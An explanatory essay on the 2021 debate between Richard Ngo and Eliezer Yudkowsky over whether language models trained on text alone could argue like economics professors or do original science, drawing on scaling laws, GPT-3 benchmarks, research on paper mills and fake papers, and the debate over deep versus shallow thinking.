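# Whether language models trained on text alone could reach expert argument and real science

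## What Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2021

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. It writes by repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the text. By 2020 such programs could write passable news stories, and researchers were asking whether a program that had only learned to predict what people write could come to argue as experts do, and whether it could then discover things that nobody had yet written down.

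The version of the question discussed here comes from a written conversation in late 2021 between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderated. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine a model that could hold its own in an argument with an economics professor. Yudkowsky answered that a model might be able to do that and still be unable to do science.

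### Prediction, loss and scaling

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. To train one, developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. They measure success by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text; a lower loss is better. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token (a nat is a unit of information), and one that gave it a probability of one in twenty has a loss of 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

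Scaling means training a larger model on more data with more computing power, by the same method. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. With enough data and computing power, the curve is L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large, if the curve held that far. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a form of the law with an explicit floor and a slope that can differ from one range of sizes to another.

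### GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 applied the method to a model ten times the size of any earlier one of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next token, on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. On the Penn Tree Bank, an old benchmark text, it reached a perplexity of 20.5, down from 35.8 for the best earlier model. Users gave it a task by writing an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and letting it continue the text.

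Its abilities were uneven. It added two-digit numbers without error, but was right 80% of the time with three-digit numbers and only about a quarter of the time with four-digit numbers. People could tell its short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, close to chance. Over longer passages it became incoherent and contradicted itself, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

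In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including economics. It scored 43.9% overall and 50.4% in the social sciences. Guessing yields 25%, untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90%. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, so an ability can appear rather suddenly even when loss falls smoothly. In one small test, GPT-3 could complete the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic, but then gave the value of (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

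*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop where several participants expected much larger models to keep improving in the same way. Ngo called such a successor "GPT-N".

The GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues described was a base model, trained only to predict text. Most models people use now have had further training, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a reward for success. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, which is still imitation of human text. Then they had contractors rank the model's own answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward. Contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter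 model trained this way to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had the same architecture.

### The textbook and the professor

In a document from September 2021, before the conversation, Ngo had argued that there is a continuum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. Yudkowsky held that GPT-3 did only shallow thinking, recombining familiar patterns, and that science also needs deep thinking that invents new concepts and questions. He granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for those who expected more from scaling, but it did not persuade him that the same design with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times GPT-3's size, would match a human.

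Ngo first tried to locate the limits of narrow AI on a scale of human intelligence. He expected AI to be better at research than a "village idiot" before it became generally intelligent. Yet the village idiot already has general intelligence, and it would be odd if the limits of narrow AI fell in the small gap between him and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that they fell below the village idiot. Because that phrase suggests a damaged mind, Ngo proposed using a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence instead. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was far below such a person. Ngo agreed about common sense but was much less sure about abstract scientific reasoning, where GPT-3 at least recognised the terminology.

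Yudkowsky suggested that a person at the 10th percentile could invent a handaxe without ever having seen one, and that GPT-3 could not. Ngo asked whether people at that level do invent handaxes, and Yudkowsky then claimed only that if they do not, GPT-3 certainly does not. Invention is no use for comparing the two, because both may fail at it. Ngo turned to a different ability, talking sensibly about a difficult subject, which both can attempt.

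Yudkowsky predicted that a 10th-percentile person, given enough money to learn, could discuss one narrow field more cogently than GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on a wider range of text, but he thought this breadth did not give it depth. Ngo thought people could test this by giving such people an introductory economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what inflation is, whether it rises or falls when the government prints more money, and what happens to a price when supply increases. He asked Yudkowsky whether 0.5%, 5% or 50% of people would beat the model.

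Yudkowsky gave no figure. He objected that GPT-3 had not learned its answers from textbooks, so the human's data would not match the model's. He said a fair version would have the person read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit, write some more, and hear from a judge whether they sounded real. He also thought a month was far too short, and mentioned a year of paid practice with an editor. Ngo replied that he knew about the mismatch, and that this was the closest he could get to a feasible test.

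The objection matters if the quiz is meant to show how well each party learns from the same material, but much less if it is only meant to show who gives better answers, which is what Ngo had asked. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had collected the year before, GPT-3 beat untrained people by nine points overall, which fits Ngo's guess that it would do better by default. But those people had not studied for the test and were not chosen from the 10th percentile, so the scores don't show how much a month with a textbook would help.

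Yudkowsky doubted that this was the main issue anyway. He said that even if GPT-3 were superhuman at remixing sentences about economics, that would have no more to do with scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic does, and possibly less. Ngo replied with a stronger hypothetical, in which the remixed sentences slowly grew more coherent until GPT-N could "debate with a professor of economics and sustain a reasonable position".

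Yudkowsky asked whether GPT-N's points were ones it had read elsewhere on the internet or good points that no professor of economics had ever made. Ngo chose points read elsewhere. He thought new points would be very hard to verify, and also a very high bar, since he was not sure that most professors had produced any. Yudkowsky replied, "Then I think that you can do this without being able to do science." He compared the model to somebody with an excellent memory and a small gift for paraphrase who happened to have read that exact argument the day before. In his view, memory and paraphrase give no ability to do science, invent science, build the first handaxe or design nanotechnology.

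Ngo's choice to leave out novelty made the scenario easier to imagine and closer to what ordinary professors do. But novelty was the only part that Yudkowsky would have counted as a sign of science, so a model could do everything that remained without challenging his view.

Ngo then looked for another test and noticed that Yudkowsky's view did not rule out narrow AI producing well-reviewed scientific papers, because Yudkowsky put little trust in the review system. Yudkowsky at first recalled only hoaxes that people had written by hand, then corrected himself and linked to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. The students' program, SCIgen, dates from 2005 and generates nonsense computer-science papers complete with graphs and citations. MIT CSAIL's *How a fake-paper generator tricked scientific journals, 20 years later* recounts that a conference accepted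 one as a non-reviewed paper, so the acceptance shows lax screening rather than a failure of careful review. Springer and IEEE later began removing some 120 computer-generated papers from their databases, according to Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (2014). If a program that learns nothing can get papers published, publication alone is weak evidence of scientific ability.

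Ngo did not find Yudkowsky's distrust unreasonable. He remarked, however, that it made it "harder to produce tests that we have opposing predictions on".

Later in the same conversation, they came closer to making a forecast. Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not begin producing reasonable and correct science papers. For a GPT-5 with the same architecture, more layers and more training, his answer was still "largely 'nope'". But he added that if people did get science out of such systems, the systems would probably have learned something that amounted to deep thought. This makes the forecast a less clear test of his views, because a success would count against his expectations about scaling but not against the link he drew between deep thought and science. Ngo did not clearly take the opposite side. He thought there was a "quite magical" step in the idea of training a model on research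 papers until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology.

### Four questions in one hypothetical

The professor case runs together several questions on which a person can consistently give different answers.

Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky did not expect a model trained only on text to argue at an expert level, but Yudkowsky never said whether he did. He replied that if a model argued that well using points it had read, the ability to do real science would not follow. Whether such a model appears therefore does not settle whether he was right.

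Language researchers were divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In the survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 51% agreed that it could, and 67% agreed once the model also had images or other such data. Only 36% agreed that tests made of text, such as a debate with a professor, can measure understanding. Some respondents, it seems, thought that a model could learn to understand language from text but that a text test could not show whether it had.

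Yudkowsky said that the ability to defend known points does not bring with it the ability to discover unknown things. He did not say that no AI could do science. Evidence against him would therefore have to show a connection between the two abilities, not just a model that has both.

Yudkowsky's question about where the points came from can be answered in simple cases. When Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums, they searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found 17. An economic argument is much harder to search for, because the same point can be worded in many ways, and a new combination of old points may or may not count as new. For these reasons, Ngo's worry about verification was serious.

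### Three senses of "text alone"

People who ask what a model could learn from text alone may have any of three restrictions in mind.

"Trained on text alone" can mean that the model receives only words and symbols, never pictures, sound or video. GPT-3 fits that description. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes GPT-5 as also taking in images and audio, so it does not fit. The survey's rise from 51% to 67% concerns only this restriction.

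"Trained on text alone" can mean trained only to predict human text. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition even if every input and output is still text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clear example. The company rewarded a base model for correct answers, for code that passed when run, and for keeping to a set format, with no human reasoning to copy, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The model's output was hard to read and mixed languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so the company trained a more readable successor.

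Training on text alone can also mean that the model does no experiments. It may have read many reports of experiments but never chosen what to measure, had the measurement made and learned the result. Running code is a partial exception because the result comes from outside the text, but that result is about a computation, not about prices or proteins. Yudkowsky had this restriction in mind when he said that real tests are expensive and that simulating them can be impossibly expensive.

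Each condition can fail while the others hold. A model can learn to predict images without reinforcement learning, and researchers can type lab results into a text-only model. Brown and colleagues already expected pure prediction to reach its limits, and they suggested learning the objective from people, using reinforcement learning, and adding images. The first two suggestions abandon prediction-only training and the third abandons text-only data, but none of them lets the model run experiments.

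GPT-N, as a scaled-up GPT-3, counts as "text alone" in all three senses. A current model that argues well with an economist after reinforcement learning behaves as Ngo described but was not trained that way, so its success cannot simply be credited to prediction. Failure is more informative, because if a model with images, rewards and tools still cannot do some piece of science, a GPT-N of similar size without them probably could not either.

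## The case that a model could argue like a professor and still do no science

Yudkowsky thought that a model could become good at defending claims that somebody had already worked out and still discover nothing itself. He gave his reasons piecemeal, in answer to Ngo's questions. In a note to their first published conversation, from September 2021, he asked readers not to call any one of his arguments the main one, because what he argues depends on what the other person doubts.

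### Memory and paraphrase

Suppose an economist argues that printing money always causes inflation, and her opponent answers that central banks created a lot of money after 2008 while prices rose slowly. The audience can't tell from this answer alone whether he worked it out from an understanding of banking or read it the day before and reworded it.

The debate is evidence of scientific ability only to the extent that somebody with that ability is more likely to argue this well than somebody with only a good memory and a gift for paraphrase. If the two are about equally likely to do so, the audience learns almost nothing about scientific ability. A language model has read far more than any person, which makes it more likely to argue this well from memory and paraphrase alone, so its performance is weaker evidence than a person's would be.

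So debating well is weak evidence that a model can do science, but no evidence that it can't. Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that memory and paraphrase give a model no scientific ability at all. To support that, he needed a reason to think that a model can produce scientific-sounding text without being able to do science.

### Papers without progress

In the later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that if scientific reasoning were easy, the world's "publication factories" would produce far more real progress. In his view, people in them rearrange scientific sentences into plausible new paragraphs, often with more sophistication than GPT-3 had, but even large amounts of this produce no real progress. He believed that mentors pass the real skill to students in rare lineages. China, he said, spends heavily on universities and journals but has few such lineages, so the spending does not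 produce science. Ngo thought they largely agreed. He pointed out that the people in these factories do better academically than 90% of humanity, so if they are bad at science, GPT-3 must be very bad at it.

Something close to such a factory has grown up around NHANES, an American health survey. Programs can download and analyse its data directly. For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues searched for papers that used the survey to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a health condition. They found about 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 by early October 2024. Twenty-eight of the papers reported a statistically significant link between some factor and depression, each without allowing for the other tests on the same data. When Suchak and colleagues corrected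 for 28 tests, 15 of the links were no longer significant. The p-value for blood pressure, for example, rose from 0.044 to 0.173. Some of those links may still be real, but the papers gave much less reason to believe them than their authors suggested.

PLOS and Frontiers, two large publishers, eventually announced that they would no longer consider papers based on this dataset alone (Ide and Nakayama, 2026, *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*).

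Of the 316 papers from 2021 onwards, 292 had a primary author in China. The search was designed to find formulaic papers, so this count doesn't measure how much good science China produces, and it gives Yudkowsky's remark less support than it appears to. DeepSeek's work on training a model by reward alone is one counterexample to the remark.

Language models have also made plausible paragraphs easier to produce. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before review. Authors who started using a language model then posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the archive. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without a model, but with a worse chance in papers written with one. The researchers could only guess who had used a model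 from word patterns in the abstracts, and they do not claim to have shown cause. Still, the reversal is roughly what Yudkowsky would expect once sounding like a scientist no longer takes effort.

It is also some evidence against his low opinion of reviewers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores experts gave 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, so the experts were not simply rewarding impressive prose.

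The weak step in the factory argument is inferring people's abilities from the papers they write. People may be capable of better work but have no reason to do it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. Let x be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and y the share of reviews that rely on quick signals of quality. An author's advantage from writing for acceptance is α + βy, because quick reviewing rewards such papers. A reviewer's advantage from reviewing quickly is γ + κx, because careful reading becomes more burdensome when there are many such papers. If α and γ are negative but α + β and γ + κ are positive, the community has two stable states, one where authors explore and reviewers read carefully, and another where authors write for acceptance and reviewers skim. The same people can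 end up in either state, depending on the initial values of x and y.

Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so their model can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But it does explain how paper factories could make little scientific progress even if everyone in them were able to do science. The factories show that a lot of scientific-sounding text can exist alongside little progress, but not that the writers, or a program that writes like them, could do no better under other incentives.

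### What the nonsense papers prove

Yudkowsky would not accept published papers as a test because he distrusted peer review, and his example was SCIgen, the MIT students' program. The students wrote it in a week or two, according to MIT News. It uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for expanding a sentence pattern into smaller patterns and finally into words. SCIgen fills the last slots with computing jargon, and the result is grammatical but meaningless. The abstract of the accepted paper contains the clause "we confirm that SMPs can be made stochastic, cacheable, and interposable".

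MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* reported at the time that the students submitted two papers and the conference accepted one and rejected the other. The organiser said reviewers had detected several bogus submissions but had sent no formal feedback on the accepted paper, according to Lawrence Journal-World (2005).

Later searches provide better evidence of how often nonsense gets published. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* describes a detector that found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of them and quietly removed another 34, but the rest were still available. Such papers are rare in the literature, at an estimated 4.29 per million papers according to Cabanac (2021) in *Tortured phrases*. But checks that let through only a few nonsense papers per million may be much worse at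 catching text that almost makes sense.

Cabanac drew attention to papers full of strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", and suspected that software had written them. *Problematic Paper Screener*, a later article in The Conversation, reported nearly 19,000 papers with at least five such phrases each, compared with about 280 generated by SCIgen. Software that rewords other people's sentences is a crude version of Yudkowsky's man with a good memory and a small talent for paraphrase.

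Selective venues make mistakes as well. In 2025, three to five experts reviewed each submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, yet at least 53 of the 5,290 accepted papers contained invented citations, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Evidently the reviewers did not look up the references. Those papers' main results could still be right.

Part of the problem is that reviewers usually see only the finished text. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of automated research in which auditors who had only the manuscript detected flaws with 53.7% accuracy, while those who also had the records of the work reached 81.5%. Yudkowsky was therefore right that acceptance is weak evidence of sound science. But his factory argument depends on knowing that the factories make no progress. If reviewers can't tell, the argument needs another measure of progress, and he didn't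 propose one.

### All the parts of science

Yudkowsky described science as a mixture of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, all of which are necessary. If a discovery takes ten steps and a model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time but at the tenth only 1% of the time, it completes all ten a little under 1% of the time. Improving the nine steps further would hardly help. A model might therefore get better at writing, summarising and arguing while still making almost no discoveries.

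In their September conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what these other steps might be by comparing science with proving theorems. Yudkowsky, who thought mathematics was shallower than science, said that scientists have to come up with hypotheses about the real world. On most views of science, he added, they also have to think up experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose result depends on which hypothesis is true. Ngo thought that modelling the world was a matter of degree, from physics equations that are almost pure mathematics to a person moving around in a body. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of modelling mattered less than having the necessary machinery. He said that someone in the 16th century who could make one mRNA vaccine would already have nearly everything needed to make a million.

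Ngo gave his best answer to the missing-block argument in a different context. He expected few sudden thresholds in the effects of AI, because people would do whatever the machines could not. In the calculation above, a human who does the tenth step well raises the success rate from under 1% to about 90%. A model that lacks the block can't do science alone, but it can still speed up a human scientist a great deal. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, and expected people to build profitable industries by combining human work with one thing that AI did well.

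### Shallow and deep thinking

Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a great many memorised shallow patterns interacting. When Ngo asked what further thinking it would take to invent nanotechnology, or molecule-scale machines, Yudkowsky said the inventor has to think outside the box and throw away generalisations that governed earlier answers, and even earlier questions. She has to invent new ways to represent a question, and work out which questions to ask and how to answer them. She also has to do this in unfamiliar fields where nobody can train a system on a billion examples, because real tests and simulations cost too much. He kept his answer vague on purpose, hoping it would be useless to anyone building AI.

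The first handaxe illustrates the same thing on a small scale. Somebody who has seen a handaxe can copy it, but the first maker had to imagine a cutting edge in an uncut stone. Yudkowsky also thought that handaxes and modern science were connected, because the abilities humans evolved for chipping stone and dealing with one another later turned out to be good for proving theorems. A deep pattern, in this sense, is one that works across tasks that look quite different. He compared this to driving, saying that nobody could build a system that was very good at driving red cars but could not drive blue ones at all.

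Ngo asked whether AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did only a small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology, since it couldn't generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that it had no machinery for using them either. He expected nanotechnology to need new equations or other new abstractions, and claimed that steam engines hadn't worked until the mathematics of heat existed. But a good deal of useful invention came before the concepts that explain it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines, although James Watt's improvements did draw on measurements of heat.

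This dispute rested on a disagreement about how discovery works. Ngo described two pictures: in one, scientists deliberately choose hypotheses and test them; in the other, progress depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insight's consequences. Yudkowsky said flatly that the first picture was true and the second false. He said flashes of insight come to people who were looking in nonrandom places, and if they looked by intuition, past success and failure had trained that intuition. Ngo thought this was probably right about human scientists, but suspected that this might be only because evolution had done so little to make humans good at science. Yudkowsky's reason why a machine could not train the same intuition was that the necessary practice is too expensive to provide in bulk.

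### His concessions and forecasts

Yudkowsky granted that breadth was a real advantage, since GPT-3 had been trained on more text than any person has read. He expected that once AI could do some kind of thinking, it would soon do more of it than all of humanity. His one concern was that developers could now buy more shallow thinking than had ever existed on Earth, and were looking for surprising ways to use it.

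That concern led him to his forecasts about GPT-4 and GPT-5. He doubted that either would write correct science papers, but when he asked himself whether people might find any way to get such papers out of shallow systems within five years, he did not rule it out. His first thought was that a system that could do this would have learned shallow things that "add up" to something deep.

He also considered the opposite answer, that the system would stay shallow and do science by having "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", or 600,000 shallow thoughts for each deep one. He could not rule this out, but compared it to predicting in 2014 that computers would master Go before driving, which someone could have imagined and still found surprising.

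The GPT-4 forecast looks right. Liu and colleagues recount that even in 2024, a system called the AI Scientist, which ran the whole process from idea to manuscript, put wrong or invented numbers into four of the seven papers that independent evaluators examined. The GPT-5 forecast is harder to judge. OpenAI's GPT-5 takes in images as well as text and was trained to reason before it answers, so it is not the scaled-up GPT-3 he had in mind. He also never said who would decide whether a paper was reasonable and correct, and he had already ruled out reviewers.

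In September he had given a technical reason for doubting that more layers would be enough. Developers could make MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, search further ahead by giving it more computing time, but they had no similar option with GPT-3. Later models that reason at length before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, can do something similar by generating more tokens for a harder problem. This fits his guess that more than extra layers would be needed, but it also means that his doubts about GPT-3's design do not apply directly to these models.

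### Whether "deep" means more than "not yet done"

If people call a task deep until a machine does it and shallow afterwards, then the claim that science needs deep thinking means only that machines have not done science. Yudkowsky recognized this problem. People had expected Go to need much deeper thought than chess, and had expected driving to be easy for machine learning. Both expectations were wrong. He took GPT-3's success as evidence partly that AI was moving faster than he had thought, and partly that its task needed shallower thinking than he had thought. The second conclusion is reasonable once or twice, but drawing it every time would make the concept of deep thinking empty. Soares later listed whether "deep generality" is a good concept as one of two main points of disagreement.

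Ngo and Yudkowsky had agreed that if a system has only memorised shallow patterns, it should fail on an example slightly outside its training data. This test does not depend on success. Yudkowsky wanted to say that GPT-4 might learn to predict 27 × 18 and still be unable to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But his example failed because, as he immediately admitted, Codex, OpenAI's code-writing version of GPT-3, had shown that the two tasks were very close.

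The test is still a good one in principle, but applying it requires knowing what was in the training data and what counts as slightly outside it, which is hard when the data is much of the internet. A failure can also have a narrower cause than poor reasoning. Ngo imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days that then loses track of one lasting a month. It might reason very well but lack long-term memory because its training never required it.

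Arguing with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky called a generalisation "surface" if people extend it past a change in whatever had been causing it. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. If the trend depends on how fast human engineers think, nobody should expect it to continue unchanged once machines design the chips. On this definition, knowledge is deeper if it still holds after larger changes in the underlying causes. An examiner could measure that in a language model by altering the causes in a problem and checking whether the answers change as they should, without waiting for the model to discover anything. But this definition covers only knowledge, and Yudkowsky also uses "deep" for a way of thinking. He supported his further claim, that anyone with deep knowledge must also think in the way that discovers it, mostly with analogies.

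### Einstein and the data

In essays from 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky argued that most of the work of science lies in finding a hypothesis worth testing. Arithmetic supports this when there are many possibilities. Suppose there are a million equally likely hypotheses and one is true. Raising the true one to a probability of 10% takes evidence that multiplies its odds by about 111,000, while going from 10% to 80% takes only another factor of 36. Yudkowsky's favourite example of deep thinking was Einstein. He held that Einstein had found general relativity largely by asking what sort of laws physics has, and had used the orbit of Mercury only to check the answer.

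Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, objected that this gets the history wrong. Einstein spent more than a year on the wrong approach and abandoned it partly because his calculations did not fit Mercury's motion. Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that Einstein must still have ruled out nearly every possible theory by reasoning, because otherwise a few numbers about one planet could not have picked out the right one. Both points seem correct. Reasoning narrowed the search enormously, but Einstein still needed an observation to correct it, which makes the case less one-sided than Yudkowsky presented it.

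If even Einstein needed data to discover he was wrong, as in the corrected story, a model that can never check its ideas against the world has a serious handicap, however well it thinks. But the story also suggests that discovery depends less on one deep thinker getting everything right. A system with poorer judgement might make up some of the difference by trying many more ideas, provided they are easy to check.

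### What would count against him

Yudkowsky's last concession, that enough shallow learning might add up to something deep, seems to make his view compatible with any result. He was right about scaling if scaled-up models do no science, and he can say they must have become deep if they do. He has also never offered much of a record to judge him by. When Ngo asked whether he had made predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent, he could not think of any. He did not claim certainty, and told Ngo that they would not be having the debate if his view were as well established as the laws of thermodynamics that rule out perpetual-motion machines.

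Even with this concession, a larger GPT-3 that did original science would refute Yudkowsky's expectations about scaling. It would not by itself refute his belief that science requires deep thinking, because a discovery made by shallow means may look the same on paper as one made by deep means. To test that belief, someone would have to examine the model that made the discovery. If the model kept producing new and correct results but failed whenever an examiner changed the causes in a problem it had just solved, it would be the shallow scientist that Yudkowsky thought barely possible.

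## The case that better prediction of text leads by degrees to science

Ngo saw memorising patterns and general intelligence as two ends of a continuous spectrum, with GPT-3 somewhere along it. If he was right, a model that kept getting better at predicting text might go from repeating economists to reasoning like them, and eventually to making discoveries, without anyone having to add a missing component.

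### From memorising to understanding

In his September 2021 document, Ngo gave a reason for expecting this. A system that memorises more and more patterns has to "start understanding them at a high level of abstraction" and work out some parts of a pattern from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a picture of that world.

Addition is a simple example. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, which a large network could store. For numbers below 10,000 the table has 100 million entries, while the rule for adding column by column stays the same length. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that networks store examples at first because that is easiest, but that the internet contains too much arithmetic to store, so with enough training the most compact way to predict it is to do the calculation.

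GPT-3's uneven arithmetic looks like a stage between memorizing sums and learning the rule for addition. It got most three-digit sums right without having seen them, so it had learned more than a table of answers, but it failed most four-digit sums, which it would have got right if it had fully learned the rule.

Yudkowsky replied "Correct" to Ngo's sentence about memorising. He doubted only that a GPT-like design could keep getting deeper until it matched people, who reach their depth from far fewer examples. Earlier designs had learned the shallower patterns in language and then struggled with deeper ones, and he thought GPT's design might stall in the same way, but later. Ngo had no strong view on whether AI would need new designs. He also admitted that his position deserved less credit because he had come to it after the GPT models appeared, having previously been closer to Yudkowsky's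 view.

The two therefore disagreed about how far one design could go. Yudkowsky would not list the abilities that a GPT-like system lacked, for the same reason that he kept his remarks on nanotechnology vague, which left Ngo with little to examine. Ngo expected general AI to come from a mixture of prediction and reinforcement learning, both on limited tasks and towards long-term goals, and did not claim that prediction would be enough.

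### Chimpanzees, villagers and Einstein

Yudkowsky's main example of a sharp change in ability was human evolution, since humans built computers while chimpanzees, their close relatives, do no science. Ngo replied that human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and diverged too recently, for humans to have acquired a whole new way of thinking. He thought smaller causes explained the difference. Human brains are several times larger. Babies attend to speech and copy what they see, which makes people much better at learning from each other, and they grow up surrounded by things worth learning. On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but evolution never adapted it to technology because they had almost no culture to build on.

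A language model learns from human culture from the start, so it can't get the sudden boost that culture gave our ancestors. Ngo therefore expected AI to improve more smoothly than humans had. His view also led him to think that a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence would be better at research than humans if evolution had fitted it to abstract reasoning as closely as it fitted chimpanzees to their physical surroundings. Yudkowsky found this hard to picture, and to him it seemed to assume that training can make a mind good at anything without much general intelligence. Ngo himself called the thought experiment "pretty weird" and wasn't sure it added much.

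A little direct evidence comes from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe. Ngo found the results moderately impressive, but people have tried this only a handful of times and probably reported the successes too generously. The chimpanzee argument shows that a huge difference in achievement can arise without a huge difference in method. But life in the forest didn't direct chimpanzees' intelligence at science, and the argument can't show that predicting text would do so for a network.

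Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He argued that a history looks smooth mainly to people who don't know it in detail, and that if culture or language turned out to be a threshold for humans, people should expect some other strange threshold in AI, whose details they don't yet know.

Ngo's other argument was that ordinary people and Einstein are so alike that AI would be unlikely to get stuck between them. To test how narrow the gap was, he asked how science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky thought science might never get past its present point, because humanity is "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science". Ngo thought this would be a surprising coincidence. Yudkowsky answered that if less intelligence were enough, a less intelligent species would already have built the internet and would be having the same conversation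 on it.

That answer explains the coincidence for one threshold, since whoever crosses it first will probably be close to it. But Ngo pointed out that humans also seem only just capable of civilisation, and that people can improve a plough by tinkering but would never reach relativity that way. Humans could have only just managed farming and still gone on to build computers only if the two require similar levels of intelligence. Yudkowsky agreed that the band was narrow, which supports Ngo's case because it means that a small improvement in minds let people achieve far more.

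Yudkowsky widened his estimate of the gap between ordinary people and Einstein a little, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. He still expected AI to cross it quickly. He said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that held humanlike conversations and were ambitious enough to run their own companies but weren't much good at science. He denied that arguing well gives a model any scientific ability, but he expected general conversation and science to arrive fairly close together.

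### What perfect prediction would take

Some people made a stronger claim than Ngo's, that predicting text perfectly requires the abilities of the people who wrote it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out their argument to reject part of it. In his version, developers can keep lowering the loss with more data and computing power, perhaps until only the real randomness of text is left. A model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities, because lacking any of them would make some of its predictions less accurate. The last step of the argument is that lowering the loss produces intelligence quickly enough for this to matter soon.

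One of his examples was a roundtable of the world's leading economists. To predict the transcript perfectly, a model would have to imitate each economist's way of thinking, traces of personal bias and new arguments. In Ngo's debate with a professor, GPT-N could use points it had read elsewhere. A perfect predictor of the roundtable would also need to make points that nobody had made before, as Yudkowsky had asked.

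Gwern described how a model might reach that level, measuring its error in bits per character. An untrained model has an error of 8 bits. The error falls to about 5 when the model learns which letters are common, to between 3 and 4 when it learns words, and to just under 3 when it learns which words go together. At about 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, its text sounds human for a few sentences at a time. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits.

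As a model learns more important things, its predictions improve by less. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later whether someone in a story is alive or dead saves less than 0.0001 bits per character. Gwern concluded that the last bits require the deepest understanding, because by then the model has learned the easy regularities and can improve only by learning things like cause and effect, or what one dinner guest believes about another's plans.

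Gwern had doubted whether text prediction would work in practice. It might have needed a computer larger than the universe, like other methods that could solve every problem in principle. It might also have needed more text than exists, or have kept learning surface facts forever. GPT-3 largely persuaded him otherwise, partly because he believed its loss was half of GPT-2's. But he had compared different units. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 was in bits, while the 1.73 for GPT-3 came from a formula that gives nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was about 25%. If anything, this helps his argument, because a smaller fall in loss produced the same improvement in ability.

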